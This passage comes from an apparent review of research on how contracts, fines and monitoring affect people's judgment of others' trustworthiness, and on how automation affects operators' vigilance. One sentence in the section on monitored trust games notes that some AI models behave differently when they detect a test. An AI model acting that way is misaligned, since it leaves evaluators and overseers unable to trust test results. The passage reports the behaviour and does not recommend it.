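Kuwabara's experiment had no bad agents to accept or reject, so there is no false-alarm rate and no way to calculate d′. He measured how willing students were to trust, which is closer to response bias. The results don't show whether the contract group would have been worse at identifying a cheat.

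Real agents might also have behaved worse once the contract ended. In a companion experiment, 83 students played the agents while programs played the clients. Those who had worked under contracts gave poorer service afterwards than those who never had, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .078). If that difference is real, clients who lose a contract have some reason to be more cautious.

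### When the partners are real

Real partners can cheat, so their behaviour shows whether losing trust is a mistake. In *More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001), 154 students played nine rounds of a contract game. If the first player refused to enter the contract, both earned 50 cents. If she entered and the second player performed, each earned $1.50. If he cheated, chance decided whether the contract would be enforced. With enforcement, she still received $1.50 and he received $1.20. Without it, she received 20 cents and he received $2.50.

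In the first three rounds, the probability of enforcement was 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the session. It was 10% for everyone in the last six. These probabilities create quite different situations:

- At 90%, a cheat can expect $1.33, which is less than he earns by performing. Even selfish players should behave well.
- At 50%, a cheat can expect $1.85, so selfish players cheat. The first player should enter anyway, because even with a cheat she can expect 85 cents.
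- At 10%, a first player who meets a cheat can expect only 33 cents. She gains by entering if at least about one partner in seven performs.

In five of the six sessions, players met a new partner each round. The round-by-round results from those sessions give these rates:

| Enforcement in rounds 1–3 | Pairs | First players who trusted in round 4 | Trust in rounds 4–9 | Trusted partners who performed in rounds 4–9 |
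|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 | 64% | 62% | 52% |
| 50% | 28 | 25% | 39% | 59% |
| 10% | 27 | 48% | 57% | 72% |

The 90% session shows that strong contract enforcement can hide whether people are honest. In round 3, 12 of the 14 second players performed. In round 4, when enforcement fell to 10%, nine first players still trusted their partners, and seven of those partners cheated. The good record in round 3 was therefore a poor sign of honesty. Trusting was still reasonable, because with two honest partners in nine, the average expected return was about 59 cents, compared with 50 for refusing.

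In round 4, 64% trusted, close to the 63% in round 1 of the sessions with weak enforcement throughout. People who had just lost strong enforcement trusted about as often as newcomers, as expected if the contract had only hidden evidence. Kuwabara's contract group, however, fell below that level after equally strong enforcement.

Several differences could account for this. Bohnet's contracts compensated the victim, while Kuwabara's only fined the cheat, and Bohnet left 10% enforcement in place. The 90% condition was also a single session with 14 first players, who all heard the same results after each round. That sample is too small to settle the matter, but the result casts doubt on the idea that losing a strong contract always drives trust below the starting level.

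Trust fell most among players who began with 50% enforcement. In their first three rounds, 53 of the 78 partners they trusted cheated, so they had plenty of evidence that partners often cheated. Later they became too cautious. Over the last six rounds, they trusted only 39% of the time, even though 59% of the partners they trusted performed. Only one in seven needed to perform for trust to be worthwhile.

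Bohnet and colleagues instead argue that weak law makes people more honest over time, because first players who cannot rely on enforcement choose their partners carefully, and honest people then get more business. Across all five sessions, the share of trusted partners who performed rose from 41% in round 4 to 77% in round 9.

This requires first players who can recognise honesty. With the payoffs in this game and 10% enforcement, a cheat who is trusted gains on average 1.87 times as much as an honest partner who is trusted. Honest people come out ahead only if first players accept them at least 1.87 times as often as they accept cheats. Anna, the better judge in the invented example, accepted good cases four times as often as bad ones. Carla's ratio was 1.5, and the ratio for the Japanese students who judged their classmates was about 1.1.

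Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix, which shows that cheats win if the signs of honesty are too unreliable. Players in their experiment were anonymous and could not choose their partners, so careful selection cannot explain why honesty rose in the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, weaker enforcement would reward honesty only where people were already good enough at recognizing it.

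None of these experiments measured whether enforcement makes people worse at telling who is trustworthy. Malhotra and Murnighan's players each dealt with a single partner. Mulder and her colleagues measured trust in fellow group members, and Kuwabara's agents were all honest. The partners in Bohnet's study differed in honesty, but first players had no information to tell them apart. The experiments show that people may trust less after enforcement ends. Kuwabara also suggested that these people have failed to learn who deserves trust, but he did not test this.

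### Institutions that leave good habits behind

Other experimenters found that good institutions can make people more cooperative even in situations those institutions do not govern. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand had students at Harvard's laboratory play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and then one-off games with strangers.

One group played in an environment that favoured cooperation. After each round, the same two players had a seven in eight chance of meeting again. A player who cheated a cooperative partner earned 5 units instead of 4, but would earn only 1 unit a round if the partner retaliated. For the other group, the chance of meeting again was one in eight and cheating earned 6 units. Peysakhovich and Rand expected the first group to learn to cooperate and the second to learn to cheat. They also adjusted the starting payments so that the cooperative group would not enter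 the later games richer.

In the first experiment, with 96 students, those from the cooperative environment behaved more generously in the one-off games. In the second, with 122 students, they were more willing to pay to punish selfish behaviour towards others. They were also more likely to express trust in people in general. All these effects were weaker among students who did well on a test of reflective thinking, which suggests that the others were carrying over a habit.

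The generosity extended to a game in which one player decides how much money to give a passive recipient, so the giver doesn't need to predict what the recipient will do. Peysakhovich and Rand repeated this result online with recipients who had taken no part in the earlier games. The environment had therefore changed how people behaved, apart from anything it taught them about their partners.

This contradicts Kuwabara less directly than it seems to, because the studies made different comparisons. Kuwabara compared protected students with others who had no protection but always received good service. Peysakhovich and Rand compared a cooperative environment with one designed to encourage cheating. Without a neutral group, they could not tell how much the good environment had raised generosity and how much the bad one had lowered it. Kuwabara's study provides a partial check, because some of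 his students dealt repeatedly with one agent, and repeated dealing was also the safeguard in the Harvard experiments. Those students ended up no more and no less trusting than the baseline.

A habit of cooperation can also be a poor guide for someone who leaves a well-run institution. She may lend to a stranger as readily as she once lent to a colleague. Both of them benefit if the stranger is honest, but the habit does not help her notice if he isn't. Neither greater trust after good institutions nor lower trust after contracts shows how well people judge whom to trust.

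### Contracts between firms

Firms that do business together often have both detailed contracts and close relationships. *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust* (Lumineau, 2017) describes a long debate over how the two affect each other. Some scholars regard them as substitutes, because a contract crowds out the motives on which trust depends, while others regard them as complements. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* describes a study in which Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger take the second view.

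Besides setting penalties, a contract between firms can specify who delivers what, by which date, and whom to call when a shipment is late. Without such terms, two firms may blame each other for an honest misunderstanding. The terms also make each on-time delivery a clear success that the customer can remember.

In *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict*, Malhotra and Lumineau (2011) used records of 102 disputes between firms. They distinguished contract clauses that control a partner from those that coordinate the work, and trust in a partner's goodwill from trust in its competence. They found that even control clauses increased trust in competence.

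The distinction between goodwill and competence helps explain why findings from the laboratory and from business can differ. A penalty cannot make an unskilled builder finish a roof well, so a sound roof is evidence of skill even under the strictest contract. It is weak evidence of goodwill, because the builder might have cut corners without the penalty. In the laboratory games every partner was able to cooperate, so the players had only goodwill to judge.

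The experiments avoid a weakness in the evidence from firms, which is that firms choose their own contracts. Two firms that expect to work together for years have good reason to invest in both a careful contract and the relationship, so trust and contracts would grow together even if neither affected the other. Imbert, in *Contractual Effects on Trust in Interorganizational Relationships*, still considers the effects uncertain. He writes that earlier researchers asked whether a contract existed, while more recent ones look at what it contains.

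### What people think caused the good behaviour

Much of the disagreement can be explained by attribution, or what people think causes someone's conduct. A client with a binding contract, like the buyer in the invented market, can credit the contract for any good service. But players in the Harvard games could cheat in any round, and agents with reputation scores faced no fine, so their good behaviour still looked partly voluntary.

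Weaker enforcement lets people learn more about their partners, but what they learn may be discouraging. In Bohnet's experiment, 50% enforcement left partners free to cheat, they mostly did, and trust fell sharply. Non-binding promises also left people free to cheat, but cooperation held up. In each case trust depended on how partners had behaved, so a fall in trust can mean that people have learned something true about their partners.

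People also draw conclusions from how enforcement ends. *Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions* (Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues, 2025) reports four main experiments in which groups first contributed to a common pot under threat of punishment. Most groups then played a second round without the threat. Some participants heard that the experimenters had removed it because they trusted most people to contribute enough, some heard that the experimenters did not trust people to do so, and some received no explanation.

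Participants who heard the message of trust contributed on average 25% more than those who heard no explanation, and they also trusted their fellow players more. The message of distrust made no difference to contributions compared with no explanation, perhaps because people already expected others to contribute less once the punishment was gone.

The players received no information about payoffs between the two rounds, so those who heard the message knew no more about their partners than the others did, and had only a different reason for the change. Posten and colleagues had no group that had never faced punishment, so they could not tell whether the message fully restored trust. But their result makes it harder to blame the contract itself for the fall from 100% to 40% in Malhotra and Murnighan's game, because players in that game had heard that their own partner had rejected the contract.

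## What observers learn from monitored behaviour, 2018 to 2026

In the first section's invented market, the buyer could learn nothing about a seller's honesty from a delivery made under a strict contract. Most enforcement is less complete. An observer who knows how it affects different kinds of people can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, to calculate how much their behaviour reveals. Real observers have to guess at those effects, and in experiments they have inferred both too much and too little.

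### Why enforcement hides character

Suppose that half of all partners are trustworthy and half are opportunists. Without enforcement, trustworthy partners cooperate 90% of the time and opportunists 20%. A fine for defecting raises these rates to 99% and 85%. These made-up figures illustrate how the fine changes the opportunists' behaviour far more than that of the trustworthy partners.

An observer who meets a new partner starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that he is trustworthy. Each time she sees him act, she revises the odds:

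new odds = old odds × (chance that a trustworthy partner acts this way ÷ chance that an opportunist does)

Without the fine, one cooperation multiplies the odds by 90/20, or 4.5. With the fine, it multiplies them by 99/85, or 1.16. Five cooperations in a row multiply the odds by about 1,845 without the fine and by only 2.14 with it. As probabilities, the results look like this:

| What the observer has seen | Chance he is trustworthy, no fine | Chance he is trustworthy, with fine |
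|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| One cooperation | 82% | 54% |
| Five cooperations | 99.9% | 68% |
| One defection | 11% | 6% |
| Five cooperations and one defection | 99.6% | 12.5% |

She needs about ten cooperations under the fine to learn as much as she learns from one without it.

Defections remain informative under the fine. A trustworthy partner then defects once in a hundred rounds and an opportunist fifteen times, so a single defection cuts the odds that a partner is trustworthy to a fifteenth of what they were. Without the fine, it cuts them to an eighth. If a partner has already cooperated five times without the fine, one defection should barely change an observer's confidence, but if those five rounds were under the fine, it should remove most of that confidence. Similarly, a shopkeeper learns more about a clerk who steals in front of a working camera than about one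 who steals while it is broken.

Enforcement makes these telling failures rare. In this example, partners defect in 45% of rounds without the fine and in 8% with it. After five rounds with the fine, an observer does best by accepting everyone who never defected. She then accepts 95% of the trustworthy partners and 44% of the opportunists, and judges 75% of all partners correctly. After five rounds without the fine, she could judge 97% correctly by accepting everyone who cooperated at least three times.

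When a safeguard sometimes fails, a careful observer's accuracy is therefore well above the 50% she would get by guessing. As the safeguard gets stronger, opportunists behave more like everyone else, and her accuracy falls towards 50%.

### Observers who discount enforced behaviour

Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet (2019), in *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law*, built a model of this kind and tested it with 46 students and employees at the École Polytechnique in France. Participants played a series of prisoner's dilemma matches. Each match was with a new anonymous partner and lasted four rounds on average. Before each match, a computer decided at random whether defectors would pay a fine of 10 points a round. The fine was mild, since a player who defected against a cooperative partner still earned 50 points after paying it, compared with 40 for cooperating. Participants cooperated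 in 46% of first rounds with the fine and 19% without it.

The fine applied at random, so the researchers could compare people who had seen the same behaviour under different rules. In the early matches, participants then cooperated 69% of the time if their last partner had cooperated without a fine, 49% if the partner had cooperated under a fine, 28% if the partner had defected without a fine and 15% if the partner had defected under one. The four kinds of evidence rank in the same order under Bayes' rule.

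Galbiati and colleagues then looked at the last five matches together. Participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate if one of their partners in those matches had cooperated without a fine rather than defected without one, and about 5 points more likely if that partner had cooperated under a fine.

Part of the 5 points comes from removing the bad news of a defection, so the comparison does not show that enforced cooperation is worth half as much as unenforced cooperation. In the invented example, an enforced cooperation on its own raises an observer's probability of trustworthiness only from 50% to 54%. Replacing an unenforced defection with an enforced cooperation raises it from 11% to 54%, which is more than half the rise to 82% for an unenforced cooperation. The participants may therefore have given enforced cooperation very little weight.

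A participant might also cooperate because good treatment had put her in a generous mood. Galbiati and colleagues assumed that such moods fade quickly, while what she learned about the group should matter as much after four matches as after one. The difference between free and enforced cooperation remained when they controlled separately for the most recent match.

They also found that in early matches, people who had just played under a fine cooperated less than people who had not. This seems to contradict the Harvard experiments, in which cooperative environments left people more generous. In an earlier study, however, the three researchers had looked at later matches from the same sessions and found that fines made partners cooperate, and that people who had met a cooperative partner cooperated more with the next one. Fines may therefore harm cooperation only while people are still learning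 what a group is like.

The experiment had only three sessions, which is few for a study in which participants influence one another. It also measured what participants did. Because they met a new partner in every match, they could learn about the group but had no reason to compare its members.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Exclude the bad actors or learn about the group* (Hugh-Jones and Reinstein, 2014), did ask people to judge individuals. Its 150 participants played in groups of five. Three members each put up to 4 units into a small common pot while the other two watched. Each watcher could then vote to exclude one of the three from a larger pot, to which everyone contributed up to 10 units. In one version, watchers saw who had given what. A member who gave nothing had a 72% chance of exclusion, and one who gave all 4 units had a 5% chance. In the other version, watchers saw the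 same amounts but not who had given them, so they could only exclude someone at random.

The threat of exclusion slightly raised average contributions to the first pot, from 2.14 to 2.42 units, but made them nearly useless for judging people's character. First contributions explained 31% of the variation in second contributions without a targeted threat and 3% with one.

In some rounds, participants earned money for predicting what each of the others would put into the second pot. The group that watched people under threat was worse at telling generous members from selfish ones. In the later prediction rounds, predictions correlated at 0.52 with actual contributions when participants could not target individuals, and at 0.10 when they could. Over all the prediction rounds, the correlations were closer, at 0.39 and 0.26. This comparison is close to the test of hidden evidence set out in the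 first section, because both groups saw the same kind of information and had the same reason to judge well.

Participants discounted contributions to the first pot when there was a targeted threat, but not by enough. For each extra unit that a member had put into the first pot, they predicted 1.39 more units in the second when there was no targeted threat and 0.95 more when there was. Based on the variation that Hugh-Jones and Reinstein report, the true increases were at most about 1.5 and 0.5 units.

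### Observers who forget the monitor

Schweitzer and colleagues found a much larger failure to discount monitored behaviour. In their first study, 160 participants played at least ten rounds of a trust game with the same partner. The first player could pass her partner up to five points, which the experimenters quadrupled. She saw how much her partner returned immediately in monitored rounds, but only after the experiment for the other rounds.

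In about half of the pairs, the second player also knew in advance whether the round was monitored. These players returned more than their partner had passed in 88% of monitored rounds and 35% of unmonitored ones. The first players came from the same pool of people and knew that their partners had this information, but they still passed points in 83% of unmonitored rounds. Of 42 first players, 29 trusted their partner in every round. On average, trusting their partner earned first players a return of more than 80% in monitored rounds and no reliable profit in unmonitored ones.

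A first player might have foreseen the cheating and passed points anyway to avoid offending her partner. To check this, Schweitzer and colleagues ran a second study in Singapore in which some first players predicted their partner's choice before every round and earned $0.50 for each correct prediction. The first player now either kept $6 or passed all of it, and the second either split the resulting $18 equally or kept it all.

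First players' predictions were wrong in 17% of monitored rounds and 45% of unmonitored ones. In 83% of the unmonitored errors, the first player expected her partner to share, but he kept the money. First players may have had other reasons for passing the money, but they also misjudged their partners.

Discrimination can be estimated from these averages, together with how often partners actually shared:

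| Type of round | Partner shared | First player predicted sharing | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 86% | 82% | 1.28 |
| Unmonitored | 23% | 53% | 0.47 |

The first players were well calibrated about monitored rounds. In unmonitored rounds, they overestimated sharing by 30 percentage points and were poor at predicting when it would happen, with a d′ close to that of Carla, the weak judge in the first section. They were right 55% of the time, but would have been right 77% of the time if they had always predicted that the partner would keep the money.

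People in the study who had watched a partner comply many times still knew little about what he did when they couldn't watch. This does not prove that monitoring made their judgment worse, because the study had no group that saw the outcome of every round, and anyone would find it hard to predict behaviour they never see.

More information did not help much. In a third study, some first players saw a table after every round with all the decisions of several other pairs, marked to show which rounds were monitored. The table showed that the partners in those pairs usually shared the money when monitored and kept it otherwise. First players who saw it still passed their money in 49% of their own unmonitored rounds, compared with 47% among those who did not. They apparently gave more weight to their own partner's good behaviour than to the bad behaviour of other people's partners.

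First players responded more strongly to failures to comply than to compliance, as Bayes' rule implies they should. In the second study, their willingness to trust in an unmonitored round was about 4 percentage points higher for each act of compliance they had observed and about 17 points lower for each failure to comply. However, these figures probably overstate how much people learned from compliance. Schweitzer and colleagues counted compliance only in rounds in which the first player had passed money, so players who were more trusting from the start had more acts of compliance counted.

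A fourth study avoided that problem by asking 117 students to imagine the game. At first, they expected 41% of partners to share in an unmonitored round. After imagining a partner who had shared in three monitored rounds, they estimated a 49% chance that he would share in an unmonitored one. By then, 15% described him as a very trustworthy person in general, up from 4% after one round. Students who only imagined the game treated compliance as weak evidence of trustworthiness. Some of the excess trust in the earlier studies may have come from too high an opinion of people in general, which monitored rounds did nothing to correct.

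An online experiment by Han, Liu and Loewenstein (2022), in *Confusing Context with Character*, gives clearer evidence that people misread incentives as character. It randomly assigned participants to play different games with different people, and one of the games encouraged cooperation. Participants could then pay to choose which person would decide how much to give them in a later task. On average, they paid to have the person from the cooperative game decide. Because assignment was random, the two people differed systematically only in the incentives they had faced.

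The trusting participants in these studies resemble a manager who judges her staff by how they behave during announced inspections. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, so people who rely on test results may misjudge how those models behave the rest of the time.

Schweitzer and colleagues suggest why their participants gave compliance too much credit, while participants in the studies by Strickland and by Malhotra and Murnighan gave it too little. A binding contract leaves a partner no choice, so the other player can easily see why he cooperated. Strickland's supervisors could just as easily see which worker they had watched more. In the trust games, however, a partner could cheat in a monitored round, and the only penalty was that the first player might stop trusting him, so she could easily mistake his restraint for honesty. If this explanation is right, people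 will discount good behaviour most readily when a safeguard is strict and visible, and least readily when it works through mild pressure that they don't notice.

### One model, two errors

Both mistakes can be expressed in the invented example. An observer who forgets about the fine treats every enforced cooperation as if the partner had chosen it freely, and multiplies the odds by 4.5 instead of 1.16. An observer who dismisses everything that happens under the fine multiplies the odds by 1, whatever the partner does. After five rounds under the fine, they would reach these conclusions:

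| Observer | After five cooperations | After a single defection | Trustworthy partners accepted | Opportunists accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows correctly for the fine | 68% | 6% | 95% | 44% |
| Forgets the fine | 99.9% | 11% | Nearly 100% | 97% |
| Dismisses enforced behaviour | 50% | 50% | No basis for choosing | No basis for choosing |

The first two columns of figures give the probability each observer assigns to the partner being trustworthy. The last two are based on the assumption that each observer accepts any partner she thinks is more likely to be trustworthy than not.

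The observer who forgets the fine accepts far too many partners. Among partners who all worked under the same fine, however, she still ranks those with fewer defections higher, and she could raise her standard if someone told her it was too low. In that case, her mistake is mostly one of response bias and calibration.

This mistake can lead the observer to rank people wrongly when they worked under different rules. Suppose one candidate cooperated in all five rounds under the fine and another in four of five rounds without it. The first has a 68% probability of being trustworthy and the second 98%. She would still choose the first, because that candidate cooperated more often. An employer might make the same mistake by choosing an applicant with a spotless record in a closely supervised job over one with a small blemish from years of working alone.

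An observer who dismisses all enforced behaviour avoids overconfidence but gets no better at telling trustworthy people from untrustworthy ones. She also ignores defections under the fine, which are the most informative events she could see. In practice, few people would overlook such defections. Galbiati's participants reacted more strongly to defections under a fine than to any others, so they were not dismissing enforced behaviour altogether. Dismissing only the good behaviour would be a much smaller error, since good behaviour under enforcement is weak evidence anyway.

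An observer who is 68% sure of her partner after seeing five enforced acts of cooperation has good reason to be more cautious than one who has seen five voluntary acts. Her caution is a mistake if it is greater than the evidence justifies. An experimenter can check this only by also measuring how partners behave without enforcement.

### When enforcement brings character into view

In all these examples, the safeguard acts on the person whose character is being judged. Safeguards that protect that person, or record what he freely chooses to do, can make his character easier to judge.

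Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, ran experimental labour markets with 629 participants in Zurich. Each market had seven employers and ten workers. An employer offered a wage and asked for an effort level from 1 to 9, and the worker then chose how hard to work. More effort benefited the employer and cost the worker money. No contract in any version of the experiment could force a worker to make an effort.

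The versions differed in what else was enforceable. Under the weakest rules, employers could break their wage promises and workers got new identification numbers every period, so nobody could build up a record. Under the middle rules, wage promises were binding. Under the strong rules, workers also kept their numbers, so employers could rehire those who had done well.

Bartling and colleagues separately varied how much employers trusted workers at the start. Some employers saw an example from a past session in which well-paid workers had worked hard. Others saw one in which workers had done little at any wage. Both examples were real. Average effort over the 15 periods was as follows:

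| Rules | Employers began with low trust | Employers began with high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wages not binding, no lasting identities | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Binding wages | 2.3 | 3.7, with the advantage fading over time |
| Binding wages and lasting identities | 3.3 | 5.5 |

Trust and enforcement were complements here, meaning each was worth more when the other was present. Trust made the largest difference under the strong rules. It made no difference under the weakest rules, because workers soon learned that employers rarely paid what they promised, and even workers willing to return a favour stopped trying.

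Bayes' rule helps explain why. Employers could not observe effort, only whether the work produced a good result. The maximum effort of 9 gave a 90% chance of a good result and an effort of 2 gave a 20% chance, the same rates as for the unenforced partners in the invented example. When wages were high, some workers gave a great deal of effort and others very little, so a good result was strong evidence that a worker repaid generosity. Nearly everyone gave an effort of about 2 when wages were low, so a good result was a matter of luck and gave employers no information about the worker.

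Trusting employers under the strong rules took advantage of this by paying new workers 41 points on average and offering about 50 to those they chose to rehire. They were 28 percentage points more likely to let a worker go after a bad result. By the time they were paying more than 50, they had mostly found workers who gave high effort, with 88% at those wages giving 6 or more. Under the middle rules, where employers could not recognise a worker from one period to the next, workers paid the same wages gave anything from the least effort to the most.

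Distrustful employers had the same tools but offered new workers 13 points on average. They got little effort, as they had expected, and never found out which workers would have responded to better pay. This closely resembles the vicious circle that Yamagishi described, except that the experimenters created the distrust by showing randomly chosen employers a discouraging example. It also shows that a lack of enforcement is not enough to reveal character. Someone has to take a risk on another person first, and binding wages and lasting records made that risk worth taking.

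The experiment narrows the claim that safeguards weaken judgment. A penalty that forces workers to perform hides the differences between them, but a binding promise to pay them or a record of their past results can reveal those differences. Many people would call such a record a reputation system rather than contract enforcement. This distinction is consistent with Kuwabara's finding that students who had used reputation scores remained more trusting than those who had relied on contracts.

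Yet records can also put pressure on workers. In another version of the experiment, every employer could see the results of every worker who had a contract. Even employers who began with low trust then got about as much effort as trusting employers did under the strong rules. Slacking off could now hurt a worker's reputation with every employer, so selfish workers had a good reason to work hard. Bartling and colleagues conclude that strong enough enforcement can replace trust. However, an employer in such a market learns less about who would work hard if no one could see their results.

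Some of this pressure already existed under the strong rules. Effort in the high-trust markets fell in the last few of the 15 periods, when workers had little left to gain from being rehired. In two more markets that ran for 25 periods, effort stayed high for ten periods longer and fell only near the end. Bartling and colleagues accept that some workers who seemed to repay generosity were selfish people imitating those who did. Employers had learned whom to hire while the relationship lasted, but they could not tell the imitators from the workers who really did repay generosity until there was no more work to offer.

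## Operators who watch reliable automation, from 1983

Operators who supervise a reliable automatic system rarely see it fail, but their job is to step in when it does. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation takes away much of what they need to do this. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

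Lisanne Bainbridge observed in "Ironies of Automation" that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. He watches the controls and takes over when something goes wrong. By then the process is probably behaving strangely, so he needs more skill than usual, but he has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, in a few steps, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become inexperienced again. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get that feel, but there is no time to do this in an emergency.

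The first automated plants could rely on operators who had learned the work by hand, but later operators would not have that skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge cited research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but someone still has to notice when the alarm stops working.

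Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault. If a tank leaks slowly, a controller that pumps in more water keeps the level steady, and nobody sees a problem until the pump can no longer keep up. Similarly, a client can't tell which agents are honest if the contract makes them all look honest. Her short paper therefore describes all three ways a safeguard might weaken judgment: by hiding evidence, reducing attention and eroding skill. It barely discusses the size of these effects, which later researchers tried to measure.

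### Missed failures and wrong advice

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed high for some participants, stayed low for others, and switched between high and low every 10 minutes for the rest.

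After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Boredom can't fully explain the missed failures, because the people with the least to do performed well. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

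In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared people who had an automatic aid with people without one. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

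Among 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The average numbers of correct responses, some of them worked out from Skitka's totals, were as follows:

| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
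| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

For the silent events, Skitka counted any response as correct, because it showed that the student had noticed something. Students without the aid got full marks in the third row because they had no wrong instruction to follow.

The aid improved the overall score, but students who had it missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Skitka calls both kinds of mistake "automation bias".

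On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They underestimated it and still depended on it when it failed, so a survey of their opinions would have found too little trust rather than too much. Their sense of responsibility seems to have mattered more than their estimates of reliability. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events (r = .44) and followed more wrong instructions (r = .66).

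Another of Skitka's experiments suggests that people can weigh an aid's advice sensibly once they look at the other information available. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft with engine trouble. The flight computer told them to shut down one engine, while the gauges indicated that the other engine was failing. Each question stated how often the computer and the gauges were right. Most students chose the more reliable source, and on average they had no preference for the computer. Skitka took this as evidence that people follow wrong instructions because they don't check the other information, not because they see it and dismiss it.

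If so, the students with the aid had lost attention rather than judgment. But the questions gave each source's reliability as a percentage, so the students, unlike a real pilot, did not have to work out for themselves which source deserved trust.

### Why rare failures are easy to miss

A safeguard that removes most failures makes failures rare for whoever checks afterwards. Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity in visual search tasks, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to this effect in 2005.

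*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, with an average shift in response bias of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets changed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which is not reliably different from zero. In the first section's example, rarity makes Anna behave like Ben, who accepts too many bad cases, rather than like Carla, who can't tell good from bad.

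The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that journals were more likely to publish striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the experiments also used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, while rates in cancer and airport screening are well below 1%. Detection can be much worse at such low rates. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searching for illegal items in a game found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

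Suppose a company receives 1,000 emails, half of them fraudulent, and an employee checks them all. She misses 10% of the frauds, so 50 get past her. The company then installs a filter that removes 99% of the frauds, leaving five among 505 emails. Now that frauds are rare, she misses 40% of them, and two get through.

The filter has made the company much safer. But a manager who remembers that the employee used to catch 90% of frauds will expect her to let through only one in ten of those that pass the filter, when she actually lets through four in ten. If the filter breaks down one morning, she will face 500 frauds when she is least inclined to suspect any. She would probably become more suspicious after finding several, because she can still tell a fraud from a genuine email. If the filter failed only on one new and unusual kind of fraud, she would get no such warning.

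### When checking less makes sense

Someone who rarely finds anything has good reason to demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, so a high miss rate does not prove complacency.

Signal detection theory gives the best cut-off for such a person:

c = ln(N × F ÷ M) ÷ d′

Here N is the number of harmless cases for each dangerous one, F is the cost of a false alarm, M is the cost of a miss, and ln is the natural logarithm. Consider an airport screener who, with a neutral cut-off, misses 10% of weapons and stops 10% of harmless bags. Her d′ is 2.56. If one bag in 100 contains a weapon, the results for 10,000 bags depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm:

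| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best c | Weapons missed, out of 100 | Harmless bags stopped, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.79 | 70 | 10 |
| 7 times as high | 1.03 | 40 | 103 |
| 99 times as high | 0 | 10 | 990 |

A screener who only wants to make as few errors as possible should miss 70% of the weapons. A miss rate of 40%, like the employee's in the email example, is best if a miss is about seven times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be reasonable for someone who proofreads a newsletter, but an airport presumably considers a missed weapon far more than seven times as bad as a needless bag search.

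By this standard, Skitka's students with the aid seem to have checked too little. Students without it noticed nearly all of the six silent events, and their steering was not measurably worse, so watching the gauges interfered little with steering. Those with the aid watched the gauges less closely but didn't steer better or find the task easier. It is harder to tell whether participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment were complacent in this sense, because paying more attention to malfunctions might have made them worse at steering or managing fuel.

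Even so, the aid was worth having if all errors were equally serious. It added about 11 correct responses when it was right and removed about six when it was silent or wrong. It would have done more harm than good only if the errors it caused were at least 1.8 times as serious as those it prevented. That could easily be true in a cockpit, because the events an alarm system misses may include the most dangerous ones.

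### Which flying skills pilots lose

Researchers can study airline pilots to see how years of automation affect experts. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots in instrument flying, then tested them after four months without practice. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

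Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. Only two ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that shows a pilot how to steer. None practised navigating without the flight computer.

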